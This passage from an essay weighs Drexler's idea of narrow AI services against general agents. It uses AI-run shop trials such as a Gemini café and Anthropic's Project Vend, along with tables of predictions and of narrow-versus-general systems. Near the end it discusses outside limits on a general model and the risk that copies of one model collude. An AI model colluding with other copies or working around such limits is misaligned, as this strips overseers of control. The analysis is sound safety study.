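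Longer trials are a fairer test. Andon Labs also put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human staff to serve customers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity, hired staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including some setup costs. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish used, and on some days it failed to order bread. An Andon Labs employee suggested that earlier orders were no longer in the text available to the model.

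An agent called Luna, which managed the staff at a San Francisco shop, also had memory problems. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision may have been reasonable, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and someone had to remind it.

The most encouraging trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), involved some division of labour. A Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. At first it lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic then switched to newer models and added a second agent as chief executive, to set business goals and approve Claudius's strategies. The business became profitable. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although the chief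 executive struggled to assert its authority.

Anthropic changed the models, the software and the number of locations as well as the hierarchy, so the result doesn't show how much the division helped. None of these experiments ran a divided system and a general agent on the same business under the same conditions. They also didn't include a person with the same money and time, who might have earned nothing in three days too. The experiments do show that current agents are poor at running a whole business, even though they can do some parts of it very well.

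### Which predictions have held?

| Prediction | Made by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will use many AI systems for bounded tasks, not one agent for everything | Drexler | Mostly held, though the tasks are getting longer |
| Each kind of task will have its own specialised system | Drexler | Mostly failed, because one general model can do many tasks |
| General agents will need conceptual breakthroughs | Drexler | Looks wrong, since developers built agents by giving general models tools |
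| Systems trained end to end will replace structured ones | Ngo and Shah | Held within many tasks, not yet for whole companies |
| Harmful services will arrive well before protective ones | Dai | Unclear, because general models brought both |
| People with AI tools will nearly match agents on large, important tasks | Grace | Still plausible for running a business, weaker for software |
| A person who only checks advice won't slow a company much | Shah | Untested in companies that compete with AI-run ones |
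| Companies will remove chief executives who can't improve on AI advice | Ngo | Untested, because AI advice isn't yet that good |

The last two rows matter most for a company that wants to keep people in charge, but the business experiments can't settle them. Agents that make mistakes such as ordering too many gloves put little pressure on human managers. If later models run shops well, that pressure could grow quickly, and a company would have much less time to find out whether its checks were worth their cost.

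### Is a general model with a narrow target still narrow?

In 2019, an AI system given a narrow target was usually narrow itself. A company can now give the same general model a hundred different targets. The table compares two systems that might optimise clicks in the online shop.

| | Model trained only to predict clicks | General model told to raise clicks |
|---|---|---|
| What it may act on | The order of products on a page | Anything its tools and logins allow |
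| What score it works for | Accuracy in predicting clicks | Clicks, alongside whatever its earlier training rewarded |
| How far ahead it looks | One page view | As far as its task and memory allow |
| What it knows | Past clicks and purchases | Much of the internet, and any company records it can open |

Drexler wouldn't object to the broad knowledge by itself. A good translation system may need to know history, chemistry and law, and it still only translates. But he also relied on training to remove any ability to plan outside the task, and the shop doesn't remove that ability by telling a general model to raise clicks. The developer has already trained the model to plan, write programs and use unfamiliar tools, and it keeps those abilities when its task is narrow.

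His other safeguards still apply, because they work from outside the model. The shop can withhold customer records, erase the model's memory after each job, set a deadline and give it no way to send messages. With these limits, a general model can be quite narrow in practice.

Using one model for every job could also make it easier for the systems to conspire. Drexler thought this would be hard for AI systems that differed in their abilities, knowledge and roles. If the shop runs search, advertising, pricing and e-mail on copies of the same model, the copies differ mainly in their roles and in the information they receive.

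Cost could push companies back towards systems that are narrow in themselves. A large general model is expensive to run, so a company with millions of similar requests has a reason to train a smaller model for that job alone. This makes sense for ranking products or translating reviews, but much less for a chief executive's work, which draws on almost everything a general model can do. Cost is therefore least likely to push companies towards a narrow system for the job where an open-ended goal would do the most damage.
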